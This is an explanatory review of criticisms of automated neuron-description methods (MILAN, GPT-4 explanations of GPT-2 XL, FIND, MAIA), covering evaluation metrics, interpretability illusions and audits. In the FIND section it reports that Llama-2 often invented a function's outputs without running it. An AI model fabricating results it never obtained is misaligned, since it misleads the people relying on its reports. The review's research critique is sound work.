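# Criticisms of the automated interpretability work of Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues

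## How neurons are described in words, and why the descriptions may mislead

Automated interpretability uses AI models to explain the inner workings of other AI models. A neural network has many thousands of small units called neurons, too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers have a model write a short description of each. Sarah Schwettmann, who has a PhD in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT, is co-founder and chief scientist of the nonprofit Transluce, according to her MATS profile, *Sarah Schwettmann*. In her MIT profile, also titled *Sarah Schwettmann*, she says she aims to use AI systems to understand AI systems, with techniques that "improve as models themselves improve". Other researchers have questioned whether the descriptions can be trusted. Some tested systems that Schwettmann and her colleagues built. Others tested similar methods, so their results apply to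 her work only to the extent that the methods are alike.

A neuron is one unit of a neural network. For each input it outputs a number, its activation. The inputs in a dataset with the highest activations are the neuron's exemplars. An AI model called the explainer uses the exemplars to write a description, a short text about what the neuron responds to. Suppose a network sorts holiday photographs, and one of its neurons outputs 9.1 for a red beach umbrella, 8.7 for a red kayak, 8.4 for a lifeguard's red hut, 4.0 for a yellow taxi, 3.8 for a brass doorknob and almost nothing for the rest. If the exemplars are the top three photographs, a sensible description would be "red things at the beach". The explainer could not tell from those three photographs that the neuron also responds, less strongly, to the taxi and the doorknob.

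### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a system that describes neurons in image networks. MILAN is a one-shot method, meaning that it describes a neuron from a fixed set of data without running experiments. The data are the 15 images that activate the neuron most. Most of these networks compute a neuron's output separately for each patch of an image, so each image also comes with a mask that marks the patches where the neuron fired strongly.

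To learn how people describe such sets, the team took exemplars from about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers saw each set and wrote a sentence about what the marked regions contained, which gave roughly 60,000 annotations. The team then trained two models on them. One is a captioning model that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the exemplars E would write the description d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

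pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The subtraction penalises phrases that would fit almost any neuron. To use the beach neuron again with invented numbers, suppose 4% of people who see its exemplars would write "colourful things" and 3% would write "red things at the beach". A captioning model on its own would pick the first phrase. But people write "colourful things" for 2% of all neurons, and "red things at the beach" for only one in 10,000. Using natural logarithms, the generic phrase scores log(0.04/0.02), or 0.7, and the specific one scores log(0.03/0.0001), or 5.7.

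In practice the full penalty produced clumsy text, because it also lowers the scores of common words such as "the". The team therefore multiplied log p(d) by 0.2 and ranked only 50 candidates that already had high probability under the captioning model. Under this weaker penalty the specific phrase still scores higher, at −1.7 against −2.4, but it would have lost if only 1% of people had written it. This suggests that MILAN has a fairly mild bias toward specific descriptions.

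Hernandez and colleagues measured how well the descriptions match what people write using BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how close two texts are in meaning. On four networks kept out of the training data, MILAN scored between .31 and .38 against the human annotations. Captioning without the penalty scored .27 to .34, and NetDissect, an older method that picks one label from a fixed list, scored .21 to .25. In one odd error, MILAN produced "noodle dishes" for a neuron that a person had summed up as yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

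"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" rightly presents these scores mainly as a sanity check. The annotators saw the same 15 masked images as MILAN did, so agreement with them shows that MILAN describes the images roughly as a person would, but not that the images represent the neuron's behavior. The human descriptions are also an imprecise standard, since annotators of the same neuron scored only .17 to .27 for agreement with one another.

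Better evidence comes from what the team did with the descriptions:

- They deleted neurons from an image classifier in an order set by the wording of the descriptions. Accuracy fell faster than under random deletion when neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their descriptions went first.
- They audited networks that had learned from photographs with blurred faces. MILAN still found 142 face neurons in these, against 213 in the ordinary versions, and a few seemed to prefer female or Asian faces.
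- They trained a classifier on images of which half had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names. Accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions picked out 300 of 1,024 neurons as related to text, and deleting 13 of those raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons without the descriptions as a guide gained less than one point.

The last result is hard to explain unless the descriptions carry real information about the network. But it doesn't require them to be very accurate. A neuron described as "words and letters" might also respond to picket fences, and the edit would work just as well.

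### Several meanings in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network encodes each of a vast number of concepts as a combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps encode many of them. A short description of such a neuron has to leave something out or be vague.

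In the MILAN paper, one neuron responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. A single sentence can cover two meanings, provided that both appear among the 15 exemplars and the explainer detects them. For another neuron, MILAN mentioned animals and vehicles together. The team confirmed that this odd pairing mattered by pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, after which the network predicted "amphibian".

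Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on language models, which did not involve MILAN. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, they took 1,000 strongly activating text excerpts per neuron, sorted them into five clusters by similarity and had a model describe each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, had earlier been labelled "possibly monosemantic", but its clusters concerned matters as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

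Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions by how often a neuron's activation was higher on text written to fit the description than on control text, where 0.5 is chance. PRISM gives each neuron five descriptions, and the best of the five averaged 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons, against 0.64 for the earlier single descriptions. Picking the best of five inflates PRISM's score, though, and the mean over all five was 0.65, which is no real improvement. Still, if several different descriptions each do about as well as the single one, the single one probably left something out.

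Many researchers have responded by shifting from individual neurons towards "features", which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept people can recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, records this shift. The difficulty remains for methods that describe individual neurons, such as MILAN.

### Exemplars show only the top of the range

The taxi in the invented example activated the neuron at 4.0, less than half the maximum. Whether that matters depends on how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from such middling activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this using 15 exemplars, as MILAN does. They set one neuron at a time to zero in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the 15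 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for about 31%, and the top half for 77%.

Each of those 15 images matters about nine times as much as a typical one, but they are only 15 of 50,000. One neuron in the study responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, and the existing methods reported only the snow. Another responded to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, and describing a neuron like that from its exemplars does little harm. The experiment therefore measures how much MILAN is not given. It does not show that MILAN's description is wrong about the rest, although the same paper also found that MILAN's descriptions predicted activations poorly.

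*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a rival method for image networks, gives some idea of how often the remainder differs. In an appendix, it reports that descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but that images sampled from the top 1% and top 5% were often only slightly related. Descriptions of colours held up better than descriptions of objects. The paper suggests that part of the mismatch may not be due to poor descriptions. The dataset may contain few images of any one object, so a neuron for that object would have few good matches beyond the top images.

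The gap could be serious for audits. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates a case in which a model had learned a known bias that was visible in images with middling activation but not in the top images. MILAN's search for face neurons used only the top images, so its count may have missed neurons that respond only moderately to faces.

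Human ratings offer limited protection against misleading descriptions. When raters judge a description against only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, they measure recall (the share of activating inputs that fit the description) only for those top activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that such ratings ignore lower activations and don't test whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron.

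### The interpretability illusion

Now suppose someone replaces the holiday photographs with pictures of city streets. The top three might all be taxis, and the description would become "yellow cars". Each description is an interpretability illusion, meaning that it looks convincing on the examples shown but fails on others.

The name comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The experiment studied BERT, a language model from Google, and did not involve MILAN or images. The researchers fed BERT sentences from four collections and read the ten from each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling things out of coats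 and pockets. Anyone who had used just one collection would have found a clear pattern, been confident in it, and missed the others.

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers studied 25 neurons chosen at random. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's exemplars or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random ones, which suggests that most of the patterns were real. But the patterns changed between the four collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators also found patterns 82% of the time for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents any particular concept.

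Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main causes, besides the human tendency to see patterns. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ between collections. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for any direction tend to resemble one another. Some meanings did stay the same across collections. In 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but this pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs.

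Neuron 221 might be polysemantic, with each collection bringing out a different one of its meanings. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests this possibility for images, using NetDissect. When the researchers switched from one labelled image collection to another, 69 of 123 neurons received very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so polysemanticity explains little of the change. Some of it may come from NetDissect itself, which can only choose from the labels in its image collection. MILAN doesn't have this particular problem because it writes free text.

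MILAN does share the more basic problem. It describes a neuron from a single set of 15 images, all from one collection, and has no second collection on which to check the result. Its vocabulary also comes from a single dataset, the 60,000 annotations. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, identifies this as a limit on MILAN's use for other tasks. Hernandez and colleagues cite the BERT result in their impact statement and call their descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy". None of these studies repeated the BERT experiment on MILAN, so it is unknown how often its descriptions would change with a different image collection.

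More images from the same source would not solve this problem. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) prove a limit on how far a description's measured fit can differ from its true fit. With 1,000 candidate concepts and 10,000 images, there is a 95% probability that measured accuracy is within about 0.023 of the true value for every concept. But the proof assumes a finite list of concepts, which MILAN lacks, and images randomly sampled from the inputs of interest. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately violated the second assumption in their BERT experiment, and they recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets to address the problem.

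An explainer could also search for the missing inputs itself, as MAIA does. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, contrast this later system with MILAN, which works in a single step. But when the explainer is an agent that picks its own experiments, a reader has to trust those choices as well as the final description.

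## Two tests from 2023: an audit of GPT-4's explanations and the FIND benchmark

An accurate description of a neuron should let someone predict its activations on inputs the explainer never saw. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI based a score on this idea in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, which process each position in a text separately. Schwettmann had no part in the project, but Transluce later adapted its method. Within months, one group of researchers had audited OpenAI's best-scoring descriptions, and Schwettmann's group at MIT had tested AI explainers on functions with known answers.

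### The simulation score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, explain how OpenAI produced the descriptions. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training text (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's researchers record a neuron's activation on every token and pick the five excerpts with the highest peaks. GPT-4 receives these excerpts with the activation next to each token and writes a description.

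GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It gets the description and ten new excerpts, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each estimate is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator assigns to each number. The simulation score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations over all the tokens:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

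Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Doubling every simulated activation would leave the score unchanged, so the score measures only whether the simulated activations rise and fall with the real ones.

Five of the ten excerpts activate the neuron strongly, and the other five are random. Most neurons rarely activate, so ten random excerpts might contain no activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht note that the OpenAI team also checked the score against two other measures. In one, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. In the other, people compared descriptions and tended to prefer those with higher scores.

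Most of the scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the Transluce paper on Llama's neurons. In its announcement of the work, which has the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but conceded that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. It also warned that even high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. People can still find the descriptions convincing. Five members of Lee's team rated GPT-4's descriptions of some of the better-explained neurons at about 4.4 out of 5 on average. In the same study, similar neurons had an average simulation score of only about 0.23, though with a weaker simulator than GPT-4.

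*NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing polysemantic neurons, still uses the same correlation score. But low scores are hard to interpret, as Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of 400 of OpenAI's neurons. OpenAI's files list the strongly activating excerpts first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. Chen picked the rule after seeing the data, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 exploited the order. Still, a modest score can come from knowing which excerpts activate a neuron without knowing which words in them do. Even predictions based on each excerpt's true average activation scored only 0.288. A score of 0.8 would normally require more than excerpt-level information, so the top-scoring descriptions are the fairest ones to audit.

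### The audit of 300 neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited a random sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. The audit covered only OpenAI's explanations, not MILAN or any other system from Schwettmann's group.

The researchers measured both recall and precision, the share of inputs fitting a description that activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a simple example of why both matter. Suppose a neuron activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" covers every pet, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.5 because the neuron doesn't activate on half of the animals. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but doesn't cover the cat, so its recall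 is 0.67. "Pet" scores 1 on both measures.

To test precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence using each one. They then checked whether the neuron activated. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description. They checked the material by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid and removed the rest.

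Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the descriptions carry information. But about a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron did not, even though these were OpenAI's best descriptions. The researchers counted any activation above zero as active. A higher threshold could only lower precision, but it might raise recall, because faint activations on unrelated words would no longer count against the description.

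Within the sample, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not better, as the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1. The correlation within such a narrow range can be close to zero even if the score separates good descriptions from bad ones over its full range. The result does show that the score is not a good way to choose among the top descriptions.

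Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can score so well. Suppose that the description is "years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". If the test inputs are half "2000" and half "2001", precision is 0.5. The simulation score, however, depends on what turns up in ten excerpts. The five strongly activating ones all contain "2000", which the description predicts correctly. The mistake comes to light only if "2001" appears, and if 0.1% of excerpts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

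1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the random excerpts give the description no chance to fail. The true risk of exposure is probably somewhat higher, because a passage that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 as well, and the calculation leaves out the top five excerpts. But the problem is general. Random text is a weak test of a description that is slightly too broad, because it seldom contains the near misses.

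Later work supports this. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They made correct concept labels much too narrow or much too broad and checked whether the score fell. Correlation over a full dataset passed, but correlation over a mixture of top and random samples, as in OpenAI's score, failed to detect over-broad descriptions of neurons that rarely activate. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, likewise calls simulation scoring "biased toward recall".

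The recall errors are perhaps more interesting, since they show what the neurons were doing instead. One neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when these followed "on", and it failed to activate on weekdays that did not. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on big ones. Among 100 descriptions with recall errors, the researchers found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of the stated concept. More often, the neuron responded to another coherent concept unrelated to the description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

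### Do the neurons affect behavior?

A neuron can respond to years even if the network doesn't use it to reason about years. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers rerun that prompt with a neuron set to the value it has when the prompt is about 2000. If the network relies on that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer "2001".

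They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way, so they also swapped groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they used GPT-4's descriptions and scores to rank neurons, then swapped increasing shares of them. On most tasks, including those involving verbs, this changed GPT-2 XL's answers about as little as swapping the same share of random neurons. The descriptions did better than chance only for numbers.

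The swaps worked far better when the researchers instead picked neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words, which showed that suitable neurons existed. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This alternative had an advantage, because it used activations on the test inputs themselves. OpenAI also claimed only that its descriptions covered what a neuron responds to. It pointed out that a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or might be counting sentences. The swapping test therefore checks a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The test matters for anyone who plans to edit a model, but its result may not apply to every system. For example, deleting neurons that MILAN had linked to text improved an image classifier.

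Huang and colleagues end with two objections that may remain even with better explainers. One is that natural language is ambiguous. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks, and "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to", which makes them hard to prove wrong. Researchers could train explainers to use a stricter form of English, but readers would then need training to understand it, so Huang and colleagues suggest a programming language instead.

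They also object to the focus on single neurons. They could not change any answer with one neuron, which suggests to them that GPT-2 XL spreads its concepts over many neurons. When they trained a simple classifier on 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. At that scale, the descriptions hardly help to find a concept that the network represents almost everywhere.

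Both objections apply beyond OpenAI's system. Atkinson and Feucht think MAIA is open to the same criticisms, that its evaluation relies too much on predicting activations and that nobody knows what form a description should take. Choi and colleagues cite the audit when they call existing descriptions "often low-precision", which they give as a reason for developing Transluce's method. The numbers, such as the precision of 0.64, apply only to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL.

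### FIND: functions with known answers

The audit could show that a description was wrong, but not what the right one would have been, because nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this problem by writing the functions themselves and asking AI models to work out what each one did. FIND appeared earlier in the same month as the audit, so it was not a reply to it. Previous tests with known answers were tiny. OpenAI's team had made 19 artificial neuron puzzles, while FIND has 2,275 functions:

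- 1,000 take numbers, such as a straight line or a sine wave. Some add noise, and some return random values over part of their range.
- 1,000 change strings of letters, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter.
- 200 imitate neurons that respond to a concept, which the paper calls an entity. A language model, Vicuna-13B, judges whether a word relates to road transport, say, and the function outputs the probability that Vicuna assigns to "yes". Sixty of these functions respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports and botany, to imitate polysemantic neurons.
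- 75 apply a factual relation, such as the one from a country to its capital. Fifty of them are corrupted, so that they return "undefined" for, say, every country in South America.

The group also introduced its first interpretability agent, an AI model that chooses its own inputs, runs the function on them and revises its guess before writing a description. For the road transport function, GPT-4 began with everyday words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "cat" and "tree". It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost zero). After a few more vehicles, it decided that the function responded to ground transportation, which is close but a little too broad. Weaker models could not do the task, and Llama-2 often invented the function's outputs without running it.

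For number and string functions, the agent also had to write code that reproduced the function. A unit test checked the descriptions in words. An evaluator, a version of Vicuna trained for the task, read the description and three examples, one from the real function and two from other functions, and had to pick the one from the real function. Each function had ten such questions, and guessing would score 0.33.

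The test is lenient. GPT-4 scored 0.23 on string functions when its code had to match the real outputs exactly, but 0.82 when the evaluator judged its descriptions. Some of that gap may come from good descriptions with bugs in the code. The corrupted relations are clearer evidence, because the agent almost always missed the corruption yet scored slightly higher on them than on the intact relations. Only two of the ten questions came from the corrupted part, so a description that left out South America could still score 0.8.

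The evaluator had also trained on the correct descriptions of the functions it later judged, which might have helped it make sense of vague answers, but there is little sign that it did. People who took the same test gave similar scores, 0.71 against the evaluator's 0.66 on entities and 0.70 against 0.72 on relations.

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of test. Weighting the published success rates by the number of functions of each type gives a failure rate of about 68% if the string functions are scored on code, and 42% if they are scored on description. By either test, the best agent of 2023 was unreliable even on functions that people had designed to have a clear answer.

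### Did experimenting help?

The paper compares the agent with a one-shot setting labeled "MILAN", in which the same language model receives ten words and the function's outputs for them. The words, two related to the function and eight unrelated, come from a list that people had made for each function. Despite its label, this setting doesn't use the MILAN system, which works on images. In a combined setting, the agent starts with the ten words and then runs its own experiments.

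| Model and function type | Agent alone | Ten words, no experiments | Ten words, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, entities | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The paper's introduction claims that the agents outperform non-interactive methods, but the entity results count against this. GPT-4 did far better with ten words and no experiments than it did as an agent, and adding experiments to the ten words gained nothing. The paper calls the rise from 0.56 to 0.89 a "small improvement", but guessing scores 0.33, so 0.56 is a weak result and 0.89 is a good one. On relations, the agent led by only 0.04.

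Schwettmann and colleagues blame the agent's tendency to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. The one-shot setting avoided this problem because people had already put two relevant words on the list. With a real neuron, a search for exemplars would have to find the relevant inputs, and they might be less tidy. The comparison therefore shows that an agent without exemplars can miss the concept entirely, but not that one-shot methods are better in general. The strong combined result on relations suggests that experiments help once the agent has relevant inputs to start from.

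These results apply to real networks only to the extent that FIND's functions resemble real neurons. FIND's imitation neurons respond to named concepts from the public database Wikidata, and each has a short correct description. The audit's weekday neuron, which also responds to "on Facebook", has no such simple label, and some neurons may have no short description at all. Even FIND's polysemantic functions combine just two well-defined concepts. An explainer that fails on these functions would probably struggle with real neurons too, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it can explain real neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues accept this, calling FIND a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. FIND also doesn't test whether a description helps anyone change a model's behavior, a question Huang and colleagues raised. Schwettmann's group used known answers again to test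 its next agent, MAIA, which it evaluated on synthetic image neurons as well as real ones.

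## MAIA and whether an agent's conclusions can be trusted

The FIND results suggested that an agent does best when it starts from relevant inputs and then runs its own experiments. MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, works this way on image networks. Its explainer, GPT-4V, is a version of GPT-4 that can read images. It writes short Python programs that return a neuron's activations. The programs can fetch the neuron's 15 exemplars from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They can also make new pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion, or edit a picture on instruction.

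Suppose MAIA had to describe the invented neuron from the holiday photographs. It would probably begin with the exemplars, see the red umbrella, kayak and hut, and guess "red things at the beach". It could then generate a red umbrella on a city street, and change the umbrella in a beach scene to blue. If the street scene scored 8.8 and the blue umbrella 0.3, the beach would be irrelevant, and MAIA could revise its description to "red objects". MILAN cannot make that correction. But MAIA would discover the weaker response to taxis and doorknobs only if it tested yellow things, and nothing in the exemplars suggests that. In the paper's real examples, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and put antelope horns on a horse.

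### The group's own evidence

The group built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector to test MAIA against known answers. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as dogs or cars, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Each neuron outputs the detector's confidence that the image contains the concept. Mechanical Turk workers saw the true label beside two descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to those of human experts using MAIA's tools 53% of the time.

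The 53% is best read as a tie. The experts described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, and with ten judges per comparison such a small lead could easily be chance. Judges also preferred the experts to MILAN 83% of the time, more often than they preferred MAIA to MILAN. As with FIND, the test covers only concepts with simple names. The detector cannot imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle tires.

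Real neurons have no true label, so the group checked whether descriptions predicted activations on new images. It sampled 100 neurons from each of three networks and used GPT-4 to write the test:

1. GPT-4 reads the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert. For each one it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, which makes 42 prompts.
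2. A second copy of GPT-4 takes each description in turn and picks, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. The researchers generate those images and measure the neuron's activation on each.

In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the best-fitting prompts produced an average activation of 3.50 for MAIA, 2.99 for MILAN and 4.15 for the experts. Almost all of MAIA's lead over MILAN came from the last of the five layers sampled. In the layer before it, MAIA and MILAN tied at 1.28, while the experts reached 2.59.

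This test can miss things that activate the neuron, because every prompt comes from one of the three descriptions. If all three mention only red things, no taxi ever appears. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between the methods, and that it depends on the methods' descriptions for relevant prompts. The test also doesn't penalize descriptions for being too narrow. "Red beach umbrellas" would match seven images that activate the neuron strongly, and would lose nothing for leaving out the kayak. Near misses aren't tested either, since the unrelated images are things like a field of flowers for a neuron described as "intricate masks".

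The best evidence for MAIA comes from a practical task. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish four dog breeds, using images in which each breed tended to appear against its own kind of background. When they changed the pairings, accuracy was 0.731. They used a standard statistical method to find the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. MAIA ran experiments on each and selected the 22 that it classified as responding to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier that used only those 22 reached 0.837.

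Some of that gain came from using fewer neurons. All 50 reached 0.779 and the 22 chosen by the statistical method reached 0.757, so MAIA's selection probably accounted for six to eight of the nearly eleven percentage points. The statistical method did better than MAIA, at 0.865, when it was given 320 extra images with balanced breeds and backgrounds, but MAIA had no such images. The setting may also have suited MAIA unusually well. The dog pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA makes its test pictures with version 1.5, so they probably looked much alike. It is less clear that MAIA could produce convincing test images for a network that analyses hospital scans, for example.

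### Confirmation bias and faulty tools

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. In one run, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than the exemplars had, then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that image. An agent's experiments can therefore make its description worse, which can't happen with MILAN because it never produces images.

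MAIA's tools also introduce errors. The image editor often fails at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion tends to attach a property to the wrong object. If MAIA prompts for a blue umbrella and gets another red one, the high activation looks like evidence that color doesn't matter. The group instructed MAIA to replace objects and never remove them, which prevented some failures. Better tools also help. In a smaller test on ResNet-152, a newer image generator, DALL-E 3, raised the average activation on the best-fitting prompts from 3.56 to 4.64.

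As a partial remedy for confirmation bias, MAIA can send images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has not seen the earlier experiments, and ask what the highlighted regions contain. This should keep the earlier results from biasing the description of the images. It does not address which experiments MAIA chooses or when it stops, and in the underwater case the problem was that it stopped too soon. MAIA also decides when to use this check. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a later agent that is built on MAIA's tools and can reuse the results of earlier experiments in new ones.

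These weaknesses matter most for audits. If MAIA reports that a network has no bias, it may not have tried the images that would reveal it. The group itself writes, "Absence of evidence (from maia) is not evidence of absence".

### The crowd-sourced comparison

Oikarinen and colleagues had objected that human ratings usually cover only a neuron's strongest activations. They tested MAIA and MILAN in a study that covers all activations. They measured the correlation, over the whole ImageNet validation set, between a neuron's activation and whether the image contains the described concept.

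Paying people to label every image would cost about $600 per description, so the researchers sampled 90 images for each. They favored images that activated the neuron strongly and probably contained the concept, then corrected for the bias in the sample:

ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) · xᵢ · yᵢ

Here n is the number of sampled images, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the activation and the concept label for image i, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. pᵢ is the chance of picking image i in a random draw, and qᵢ is the actual chance of picking it. An image that was ten times more likely to be sampled therefore counts a tenth as much. Two workers labelled each image, and the researchers adjusted for the workers' error rate of about 13%.

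To save money, the researchers first compared methods automatically, using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. MILAN came last of eight methods that give one concept per neuron, scoring 0.092 on a late layer of ResNet-50 and 0.019 on a late layer of a vision transformer, a different type of image network. MAIA scored 0.140 and 0.150, so the outside test supports the group's claim that MAIA improves on MILAN. The 0.019 is somewhat unfair to MILAN, which is designed to take a separate activation for each patch of the image. These transformer neurons give a single number, which the researchers copied to every patch.

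Five methods advanced to the human evaluation, where raters judged their descriptions of 100 random neurons per network. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, though here it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from fixed lists of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write several candidate descriptions from the exemplars. It then generates images for each candidate and picks one based on the neuron's activations on those images.

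| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.145 | 0.099 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.162 | 0.078 | 0.120 |

All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.195 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and MAIA's 0.125 for less than 2%. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the methods based on large language models did no better. These methods focus on highly activating inputs, so their descriptions are too specific to cover lower activations. The quality of their descriptions also varies more, from very good for some neurons to poor for others. The underwater image fits the first explanation well, because MAIA could have examined weaker activations but instead looked for an even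 stronger one.

MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 per 100 neurons for ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer. At that rate, describing all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300 and take roughly 255 hours on one graphics processor, while CLIP-Dissect needs about five minutes. MAIA's first run produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, so the researchers had to run it again on those.

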